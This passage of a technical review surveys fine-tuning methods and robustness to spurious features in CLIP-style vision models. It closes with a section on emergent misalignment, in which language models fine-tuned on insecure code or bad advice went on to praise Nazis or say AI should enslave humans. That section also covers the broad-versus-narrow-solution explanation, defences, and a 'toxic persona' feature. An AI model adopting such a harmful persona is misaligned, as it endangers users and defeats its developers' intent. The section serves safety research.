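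FLYP does not always protect robustness. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet and reports that FLYP averaged 55.3% accuracy out of distribution, below both ordinary fine-tuning (56.6%) and the zero-shot model (57.4%). WiSE-FT averaged 58.1% in the same comparison, but its ImageNet accuracy was almost 5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's.

### Penalizing changes

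One simple way to limit forgetting is to add λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which penalizes the distance between the weights θ and their pretrained values θ₀. Another is to add λ‖r − r₀‖², which penalizes the distance between the new and pretrained representations, r and r₀, of the same image.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues show how these penalties differ in a linear image extractor trained against a fixed text extractor. Take one principal direction of the training inputs, and let s be the sum of the squared inputs along it. Let w₀ be the pretrained weight on that direction and w₁ the weight that fits the new task best. Up to constant factors in λ, their solutions reduce to

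- weight penalty: (s·w₁ + λ·w₀) / (s + λ)
- representation penalty: (w₁ + λ·w₀) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the weight penalty produces a mixture of 99% new solution and 1% old along a prominent direction (s = 100), and 9% new and 91% old along a faint one (s = 0.1). It therefore does little to protect the features that are strongest in the fine-tuning images. The representation penalty mixes the old and new solutions equally in both cases.

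This agrees with their tests on CLIP. After ImageNet fine-tuning, average accuracy on four shifted test sets was 57.1% with no penalty, 57.3% with the weight penalty and 59.6% when the model was trained to imitate the original pretrained model.

A fixed reference keeps pulling the model towards the old solution even where the new task needs a different one. Some methods instead train the model to imitate a running average of its own recent weights, but that average soon catches up with the model and the penalty fades. TRACER averages over the whole course of training and emphasizes the beginning and the end, which keeps the pretrained model in the average. It reached 65.5% on the same four test sets and took about 38% longer per pass through the data than ordinary fine-tuning.

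Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to control which features change during fine-tuning, as well as how much. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few recognizable features from a large list. SAE-FT lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken the features that the pretrained model used for an image, but penalizes adding new ones. It kept 78% of the original features, compared with 67% for a plain representation penalty, 43% for WiSE-FT, and 19% for ordinary fine-tuning.

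SAE-FT's extra control made little difference to ImageNet robustness, where SAE-FT averaged 64.6% on shifted images and the plain penalty averaged 64.5%. It helped more on iWildCam, where the pretrained model is weak. On new cameras, SAE-FT scored 38.1, while the plain penalty scored 34.7, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning's 35.6. The SAE-FT score varied by about 1.6 between runs, so its lead over ordinary fine-tuning is modest.

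### Training fewer weights

Surgical fine-tuning trains a chosen group of layers and freezes the others. Lee, Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to adapt a network using a small labelled sample from the new distribution. They found that the best layers to train depend on the shift. For corrupted images, the first few layers worked best. LP-FT and WiSE-FT address a different problem, since they use no data from the new distribution. Retraining only the head on group-balanced data also limits training to selected layers, in this case to address a known spurious feature.

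Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze each weight matrix W and learn an addition to it, W + UV, where U and V are thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. This saves a lot of memory, but the low rank limits only how many directions can change, not how far they change. In the two-number bird representation, a rank-one addition is enough to erase the information about the bird.

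There is little evidence on how adapters affect robustness. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) compares LoRA with WiSE-FT and several penalties from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It concludes that the penalties and WiSE-FT effectively reduce forgetting, and that WiSE-FT best balances in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. It doesn't claim the same benefit for LoRA.

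### The 2025 and 2026 comparisons

Two recent papers, CaRot and StarFT, fine-tune the same CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet and report accuracy on the same four shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. CaRot uses FLYP's loss and also trains the model to imitate a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. StarFT adds a penalty meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Each table cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then the average on the shifted sets, in percent.

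| Method | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | Morelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 / 59.5 | 68.3 / 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8 / 57.1 | 81.3 / 59.1 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 / 59.4 | – |
| FLYP | 82.7 / 60.6 | 82.6 / 60.6 |
| Model Stock | 84.1 / 62.4 | – |
| CaRot | 83.2 / 64.0 | 83.1 / 63.7 |
| WiSE-FT | – | 81.7 / 64.4 |
| StarFT | – | 82.9 / 64.4 |
| Representation penalty | – | 82.8 / 64.5 |
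| SAE-FT | – | 82.9 / 64.6 |
| TRACER | 82.8 / 65.5 | – |

LP-FT's 10-point gain is now mostly of historical interest for CLIP models. In this table, LP-FT is much more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but no better on shifted images. WiSE-FT remains more competitive. Under distribution shift, its score from the original 2021 paper is only about 1 point below that of the best 2026 method.

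Small differences between the leading methods mean little. The two papers' scores for ordinary fine-tuning differ by 2 points, more than the gap between WiSE-FT and TRACER. The representation penalty's 64.5% is hard to reconcile with the 59.6% that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report for imitating a fixed copy of the pretrained model, since in their theory the two are the same method. Different penalty strengths or other settings could explain the gap. TRACER, CaRot and FLYP all averaged 42.7% across five shifted sets with an older CLIP network (ResNet-50), so the ranking doesn't carry over to every architecture.

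Some of these methods can be combined. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that adding weight averaging to its own penalty on changes in the network's outputs improved both in-distribution accuracy and robustness across a range of CLIP models.

### New domains and spurious features

A fine-tuning method can improve accuracy on sketches and still increase reliance on backgrounds. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *StarFT*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with several methods, then evaluated each model zero-shot on Waterbirds.

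| Method | Four ImageNet shifts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5% | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 27.1% | 85.6% |
| FLYP | 60.6% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| CaRot | 63.7% | 27.1% | 89.5% |
| StarFT | 64.4% | 40.2% | 90.1% |

FLYP did better than the zero-shot model on the ImageNet shifts but worse on the worst Waterbirds group. CaRot gained more than 4 points on the ImageNet shifts but only about 1 on that group. Preserving what the model learned in pretraining can't be expected to fix the weakness on Waterbirds, because the zero-shot model already depended heavily on the background.

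StarFT is meant to keep fine-tuning from increasing that dependence. Kim and colleagues asked a language model for properties that often mislead image classifiers, such as background and texture, and for phrases describing them. During training, they added one of these phrases to each caption naming a class, as in "a photo of a heron in the mountains". They penalized the model if it matched images to these captions differently from the zero-shot model. The comparison left out captions for the image's true class so that the model could still learn to recognize that class better.

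Most of StarFT's gain on the ImageNet shifts doesn't depend on naming a spurious feature. The same penalty raised FLYP's average from 60.6% to 63.2% with ordinary class sentences, 63.8% with random words, and 64.2% with background phrases. Kim and colleagues don't report the same comparison for Waterbirds, where the choice of words might matter more. StarFT's 40.2% on the worst Waterbirds group is far below the 92.9% reached by retraining the last layer, though that method used Waterbirds images with group labels and StarFT used none.

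This test measures how much a model relies on backgrounds, whether that reliance comes from pretraining or from ImageNet. It doesn't show what happens when the fine-tuning data contain a strong shortcut. The clearest evidence on that is for LP-FT and its variants, which Trivedi and colleagues tested on both Dominoes and ordinary shifts. The evidence for WiSE-FT, model soups and SAE-FT comes mainly from new domains. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on digits whose colour was a shortcut, but they measured how well it still handled the original uncoloured digits. Performance on those fell by about 38 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.1 with imitation of a moving average. Both models also learned the coloured task, but the experiment doesn't show how much either relied on colour to do it.

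The Dominoes results look inconsistent with those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that probing first gave almost no effective robustness to a spurious tint in ImageNet. The number of counterexamples probably explains the difference. The digit failed to match in only 1% of the Dominoes training images, while half of the images in the main tint experiment had a random tint. Ordinary accuracy can't explain it, because the Dominoes network trained from scratch scored 98.6% on matching test images and the linear probe scored 98.1%, yet the probe was 67 points ahead with random digits and STL pictures.

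## Whether larger vision models rely less on spurious features

Studies disagree about whether starting from a larger pretrained network makes a classifier more robust. This is partly because "larger" can describe either the pretrained network or the classifier on top of it. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on whether the researchers trained the network on biased data or used it zero-shot.

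### Larger learners with reweighted groups

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models did worse on minority groups. On CelebA, the researchers trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image scored below 40%.

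On Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18, passed its representation through a layer of random nonlinear units, and trained a linear head on the result. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 units. With enough units to fit every training image, it reached at most 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

The proposed explanation is memorization. A small model can't memorize the minority images, so it can lower the reweighted loss only by using the core feature. A large model can memorize those images and use the background for the rest. The earlier worked example on margins involved the same trade-off.

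In experiments on artificial data that varied the group sizes and the noise in each feature, larger models did worse than smaller ones when 90% of the examples fitted the spurious correlation and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the core one. They did better when the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough. Discarding most of the majority examples also helped larger models. A large model trained on the remaining examples, under 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

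None of this tests a larger pretrained network. The Waterbirds experiment kept the pretrained representation fixed and enlarged only the learner on top of it. But the results with different noise levels suggest that pretraining could reverse the effect by making the core feature clearer relative to the background, because a larger learner would then need to memorize less.

### Larger pretrained networks

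Pham, Chan and colleagues studied ordinary training, which needs no group labels, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, starting from either pretrained or random weights. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. On two CelebA tasks, the size of the pretrained network made little difference. Larger networks trained from random weights did no better or worse than smaller ones.

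This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because Sagawa and colleagues also found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size without reweighting. Only the small models trained with reweighting did better, because they had to use the core feature. Ordinary training doesn't force small models to use it, so large models do little worse than small ones.

Larger size didn't help when networks started from random weights, so the improvement on Waterbirds must depend on what the larger networks learned in pretraining. ImageNet has many bird classes but none for hair colour, which may be why results on CelebA didn't improve, though Pham and colleagues didn't test this.

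Class imbalance also affects how much increasing model size helps. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reran the ResNet experiments with balanced classes and found a much stronger improvement with size on Waterbirds, for both linear probes and full fine-tuning. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but didn't make larger ResNets better than smaller ones. A newer architecture, ConvNeXt-V2, did improve with size on CelebA. Among pretrained models large enough to fit all their training data, increasing size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points.

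Balancing the classes by showing images from the rarer class more often reduced worst-group accuracy on CelebA, probably because the network memorized the few blond men during long training. Discarding images from the larger class avoided this problem on CelebA but reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it removed most of the already scarce images of landbirds on water.

### Shape bias in very large networks

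When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, people usually classify it by shape and ImageNet models by texture. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) describes the shape bias of very large transformers as comparable to people's, citing *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). The largest network in the cited paper is far bigger than any other in this section.

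A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean a network has become better at using shape. The usual measure is

shape bias = shape accuracy / (shape accuracy + texture accuracy),

where each accuracy is the share of conflicting images that the network classifies by that cue. Suppose a network goes by shape on 30% of the images and by texture on 30%, so its shape bias is 50%. If its texture accuracy falls to 10%, its shape bias rises to 75%, although it recognizes no more shapes than before. *FlexiViT* (2022) found a real case of this. Transformers that divided images into larger patches had a higher shape bias, mainly because their texture accuracy was lower.

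Training method affects shape bias, as does size. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, CLIP training raised shape bias by 7% for one architecture and 12% for the other, compared with supervised training. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), an older comparison of mostly much smaller networks, found no relationship between shape bias and parameter count, although its most shape-biased transformer was large.

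Texture is also not spurious in the way a background is. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and in most photographs it helps identify the animal. Shape bias therefore measures a preference between two useful features, and a network that strongly prefers shape could still rely on backgrounds.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

CounterAnimal tests backgrounds more directly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of plants and animals:

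1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each of a set of ImageNet animal classes.
2. They removed unclear or wrongly labelled photographs by hand.
3. They labelled each background as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other types.
4. They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes where its zero-shot accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
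5. For each class, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and the one with the lowest in a "hard" group.

The resulting dataset contains 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used for selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

The table shows zero-shot accuracy for CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a set of about 2 billion captioned images. The letters give the size of the transformer, from B (base) up to bigG, and the number is the width of its image patches in pixels. The last column is logit(easy accuracy) − logit(hard accuracy). Effective robustness uses the same logit transformation.

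| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.88 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.86 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.79 |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.87 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust to these backgrounds. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs nearly halves in percentage points as the models get larger, but any drop tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The smallest model in the table made 1.75 times as many mistakes on hard photographs as on easy ones, and the largest made 1.85 times as many. Measured in log-odds, the accuracy gap narrows only slightly and unevenly. Larger models clearly make fewer mistakes on both groups, but the evidence that the background influences them less is much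 weaker.

More data of the same kind had little effect. For ViT-L/14, the drop was 17.6 points with LAION-400M and 16.0 with LAION-2B, which is about five times larger. With two datasets filtered for quality, DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, the drop was only 9.4 and 10.2 points. Higher accuracy explains part of this improvement too. Measured in log-odds, the gap is 0.74 for DataComp-1B, but 0.86 for DFN-2B, the same as for LAION-2B.

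Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet models were more robust than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual result on the ImageNet test sets. This comparison is hard to interpret because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which photographs counted as hard, just as a ResNet-50's mistakes had determined the contents of ImageNet-A. That CLIP model's drop of 30.2 points was the largest of any CLIP model they list. Wang and colleagues chose this method to find shortcuts specific to CLIP, and they left that model's architecture and training set out of their comparisons of size and data.

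### How much of the drop comes from the background

Photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways. The easy photographs show flamingos on water and the hard ones show them against the sky, so the birds' poses may differ too. A CLIP model could do worse on the hard photographs because of the poses alone.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to separate each photograph into objects, replaced everything except the animal with grey, and cropped the image around the animal. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without the background. Cropping also makes the animals more similar in size, so the 6.5-point reduction may not be due entirely to removing the background. They used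 the correct label to choose which object to keep, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but wouldn't be possible in practice.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the mistakes. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides each group in turn, and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted label falls. They count a mistake as background-driven if the most important regions lie mainly outside the object. For a ViT-B/16 CLIP model, 6.2% of the mistakes on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven. About 60% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

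These categories may understate the role of the background. A network could base most of its prediction on an animal's spots but still use the grass to distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah. The method would attribute a resulting mistake to the animal, even if changing the background would have corrected it.

To control the other differences, Agarwal and colleagues made a test set called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. They then changed the viewpoint, size or orientation of the objects. The table compares the three LAION-2B models they tested, before and after shrinking the objects.

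| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven mistakes | Background-driven mistakes, smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 32.7% |

The larger models were slightly more accurate, but a similar share of their mistakes was background-driven. Shrinking the objects had a far greater effect than changing the model's size. Agarwal and colleagues also credit curated data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but the difference was small among their ViT-L/14 models. Backgrounds drove 15.7% of mistakes with DataComp-1B or DFN-2B and 16.9% with LAION-2B.

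### Two shortcuts at once

UrbanCars is a synthetic dataset with two spurious features, the background and a second object. Each image shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup. The background is also either urban or country, and so is the second object, which might be a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups, and a classifier has to ignore both spurious features to do well on all of them.

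In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on this dataset with ERM reached 98.5% accuracy in-distribution but 20.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy dropped by 8.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 10.1 when only the object was, and by 61.4 when both were.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, zero-shot on UrbanCars, CelebA and ImageNet. The table gives rank correlations between the quantity in the first column and performance, measured as accuracy for ImageNet and worst-group accuracy for the other two. A correlation of 1 means performance always rises with that quantity, and 0 means there is no overall trend. The researchers repeated the CelebA and UrbanCars tests with 80 sentence templates that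 CLIP users normally apply to ImageNet.

| Quantity | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of parameters, other prompts | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Amount of training data, other prompts | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy is weak with either set of prompts, but the choice of prompts still matters. The study reports a correlation of 0.05 as statistically insignificant, but a correlation of 0.19 for image resolution as significant. It is therefore too strong to conclude that model size and accuracy are unrelated.

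Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that shared a family, training set, image resolution and patch size. They found 11 such groups, which gave 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars.

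On UrbanCars, the average change with model size differed between families. In the nine pairs from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of CLIP-like models from Google, the larger model was 14.9 points worse on average. In the other 17 pairs, it was 1.5 points better on average. The individual changes were also very large and followed no clear pattern. Across three SigLIP2 models of increasing size, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4%, then 50.4%. In one CLIP family trained on DataComp-1B, it went from 52.8% to 79.2%, then 58.4%.

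Several tests used the same four sizes of LAION-2B model, which makes it possible to compare their results directly:

| Model | CounterAnimal drop | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 13.5 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 87.6% | 78.4% |

ViT-H/14 is more robust than ViT-L/14 on CounterAnimal but 24 points worse on UrbanCars. Robustness therefore cannot be a single property that increases with model size.

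### Why zero-shot scores swing so much

A zero-shot classifier's text vectors can favour one class overall, which lowers worst-group accuracy even if reliance on the shortcuts stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's type contributes 1 to the score for the correct class, the background adds or subtracts 0.4, and the second object adds or subtracts 0.3. When both shortcuts mislead, the score is 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the prediction is still correct. If the prompt wording adds 0.5 in favour of "country", an urban car with a country background and a country object scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong even though the image representation and its response to backgrounds are unchanged.

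This could explain some of the large swings, though Sarridis and colleagues didn't separate such overall preferences from reliance on the shortcuts. Other results also suggest that details of the test matter a lot. Rubinstein and colleagues report 87.2% on the worst UrbanCars group for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The best of the 194 models reached only 86.4%, even though the collection includes OpenAI's models, which averaged 48.7%.

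The results for each group are more informative. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both shortcuts pointed to the correct class, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the object was misleading, and 0.16 when both were. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context. That is possible, but the correlation is still slightly positive when both shortcuts are misleading. It should be negative if greater reliance on context outweighed every other improvement.

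### The amount and quality of data

The correlation of 0.41 between the amount of data and UrbanCars accuracy appears to contradict the CounterAnimal result, where five times as much LAION data made little difference. The range of models probably explains much of this discrepancy. Some of the 194 models were trained on only 13 million images, and these averaged 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. They can hardly recognize anything, so more data helps them with every task.

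The relationship is much weaker among the larger datasets. Models trained on LAION-400M averaged 60.3% on UrbanCars, and those trained on LAION-2B averaged 62.2%. Models trained on CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered web images, averaged 62.0% when the pool contained 1 billion images and 60.8% when it contained 12.8 billion. These are averages over different architectures, but they agree with the CounterAnimal result.

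The evidence for curation is also mixed. Sarridis and colleagues emphasize that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two averages come from different sets of models. When they compared models of the same size and patch width, the unfiltered data could do better. A ViT-B/16 scored 70.8% with CommonCrawl-2.5B and 61.2% with the filtered DataComp-1B.

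DataComp and CommonPool are a better comparison because DataComp consists of filtered subsets of CommonPool. At the 1-billion scale, filtering raised average ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3% and CelebA worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 81.1%. On UrbanCars, both averages were 62.0%. Filtering for image-text match apparently improves the model in general but doesn't necessarily break the link between cars and their surroundings. The combinations of objects and backgrounds in the data may matter more than how clean the data are.

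Smaller patches gave a more consistent benefit on UrbanCars. In seven matched comparisons, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.8 points, with decreases in six of the seven. On CelebA, the same change raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points. Larger models often use smaller patches, so when a comparison varies both, an improvement from smaller patches can be mistaken for an effect of model size.

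### Zero-shot, probed and fine-tuned models

Results from zero-shot models may not hold for classifiers trained on the same representation. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts with linear classifiers on CLIP's image representations. They measured how well each method distinguished real members of a class from images that contained only a misleading feature. Text prompts resisted spurious correlations better, but had more trouble with ambiguous words such as "crane" and with writing inside images. Larger CLIP models did better throughout.

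Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear probe on a CLIP model for skin images and found that the probe used red colouring as evidence against melanoma. Reddening the test images lowered the probe's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The representation already contained the colour, but the probe learned to use it from the labelled examples.

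The table separates the studies by how they used the networks.

| Study | Use of the network | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Training with reweighted groups | Width of the network, or of a layer on a frozen one | Larger models did worse on the worst group |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary training | Depth, width and pretraining | Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds but not CelebA; size didn't matter from random weights |
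| *The Group Robustness is in the Details* | Fine-tuning and linear probing | Size and class balancing | Larger models generally did better with suitable balancing |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Zero-shot and linear probing | Size and type of classifier | Larger models did better; text prompts resisted spurious features better than probes |
| Wang and colleagues | Zero-shot | Size, amount of data and curation | Size and curation reduced the drop in points; more data alone did little |
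| Rubinstein and colleagues | Zero-shot | Backgrounds present or removed | More than half of the CounterAnimal gap remained without backgrounds |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Zero-shot | Size, data, backgrounds and object changes | The share of background-driven mistakes didn't fall consistently with size |
| Sarridis and colleagues | Zero-shot | Size, data, patches and resolution | Size helped on ImageNet but had inconsistent effects on UrbanCars |

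### Whether size makes the core feature easier to learn

None of these studies shows that scale makes core features easier to learn than spurious ones. The zero-shot tests don't train a new learner, so they can't show which feature one would learn first. The training studies do, but they measured worst-group accuracy rather than how prominent or extractable each feature was. A larger network could do better on Waterbirds because birds had become easier to learn than backgrounds, or because it recognized birds more accurately while relying on backgrounds just as much.

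In Pham and colleagues' experiments, larger networks improved on Waterbirds only if they were pretrained. This fits the idea that a larger network learns more from its pretraining data, at least when those data cover the task. The strong ConvNeXt results with retrained heads fit it too, but balanced data had already removed most of the background's advantage in those experiments.

The four LAION-2B models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could measure the code lengths of the animal and the background in each frozen representation, then train the same linear probe on photographs in which the two usually agree. By Marty and colleagues' formula, the probe should switch from the background to the animal sooner in a larger model only if the animal's code shortens by more than the background's.

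## When a broad behaviour is easier to learn than a narrow one in language models

Fine-tuning data for a language model can fit more than one behaviour, just as bird photographs can fit both a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background. Suppose every training example shows an assistant writing faulty code. The model could learn only to write faulty code, or it could learn to act like someone who wants to cause harm. Both fit the examples, and they differ only on prompts that the examples don't cover.

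### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported that models often learn the broad behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the examples never mentioned. When asked unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or wrote that AI should enslave humans, which the original model almost never did. The table combines Quanta's figures with the control experiments in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

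| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Only 500 different examples | Few |
| Secure code, same requests | None |
| Same insecure code, requested for teaching purposes | None |
| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Some |

The teaching control is the most informative because the assistant's code was identical and only the requests changed. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so a harmful character no longer explains the code better than a helpful one.

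Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with dangerous requests. The insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often, so the effect isn't just that fine-tuning makes models refuse less.

Turner and colleagues then produced a stronger effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. A rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix, about the smallest change that low-rank fine-tuning allows, was enough to cause the effect.

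### Comparing the broad and narrow solutions

Soligo, Turner and others later argued that models learn the broad solution because it is easier to reach from the pretrained weights. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument: broad misalignment requires a weight change with a smaller norm and is more stable than narrow misalignment.

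This comparison requires a narrow solution, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely finds. Soligo and colleagues suppressed the broad behaviour by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. When applied to prompts outside the narrow domain, such a penalty discourages the broad behaviour without restricting the narrow one. A little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general again.

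The earlier two-feature arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "harmful character" coordinate has size 1 on every prompt and a "medical" coordinate has size 0.3 on medical prompts only. Fine-tuning must change the output on medical prompts by 1.

| Solution | Weight on character | Weight on medical | Norm | Change on medical prompts | Change on other prompts |
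|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Narrow | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, with equal loss, but the narrow one needs a change 3.5 times as large. If the size of the change is limited, the broad solution reaches a lower loss. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the broad solution. Under cross-entropy loss, further training from the narrow solution still adds 1 to the character weight for every 0.3 it adds to the medical weight, so the broad behaviour returns.

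Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would reach an equally low training loss with less broad misalignment. None clearly did. This supports the claim that ordinary training favours the broad solution, though the runs may all have reached similar solutions.

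A result on merged models suggests that the broad behaviour is not more stable than the narrow one in every sense. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, averaged a misaligned model's adapter with a harmless one. With 40% of the weight on the harmless adapter, a model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of its narrow misbehaviour but only 10% of its broad misalignment.

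The two findings are compatible because shrinking an update and continuing to train it are different tests. In the invented example, the broad solution shifts answers to medical prompts by 1 and answers to other prompts by 0.92. Shrinking it to 60% reduces these shifts to 0.60 and 0.55, so if answers turn harmful at 0.58, only the medical ones remain harmful.

### Counterexamples to the harmful character

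If models learn the broad solution because the training data don't rule it out, adding good answers from other domains should help prevent that. Kaczér and colleagues compared this approach with other defences, including a KL penalty. The penalty prevented broad misalignment but also blocked the narrow behaviour, probably because they computed it on the fine-tuning examples, where it discouraged the model from learning the intended answers.

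Mixing in randomly chosen benign examples had only a moderate effect and made answers less coherent. The best method excluded refusals and chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. These examples are the strongest evidence against the harmful character, and they play the same role as the counterexamples in the word-overlap experiments.

Researchers still disagree about how well mixing works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially when its prompts are longer.

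### A persona already present in the model

The example assumed a single coordinate for harmful character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for one in GPT-4o. (This is an OpenAI team, unrelated to the CounterAnimal study by another Wang.) They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then:

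1. measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice;
2. took the 1,000 features that rose most;
3. added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and subtracted it from those of misaligned models;
4. kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the standard test detected any misalignment.

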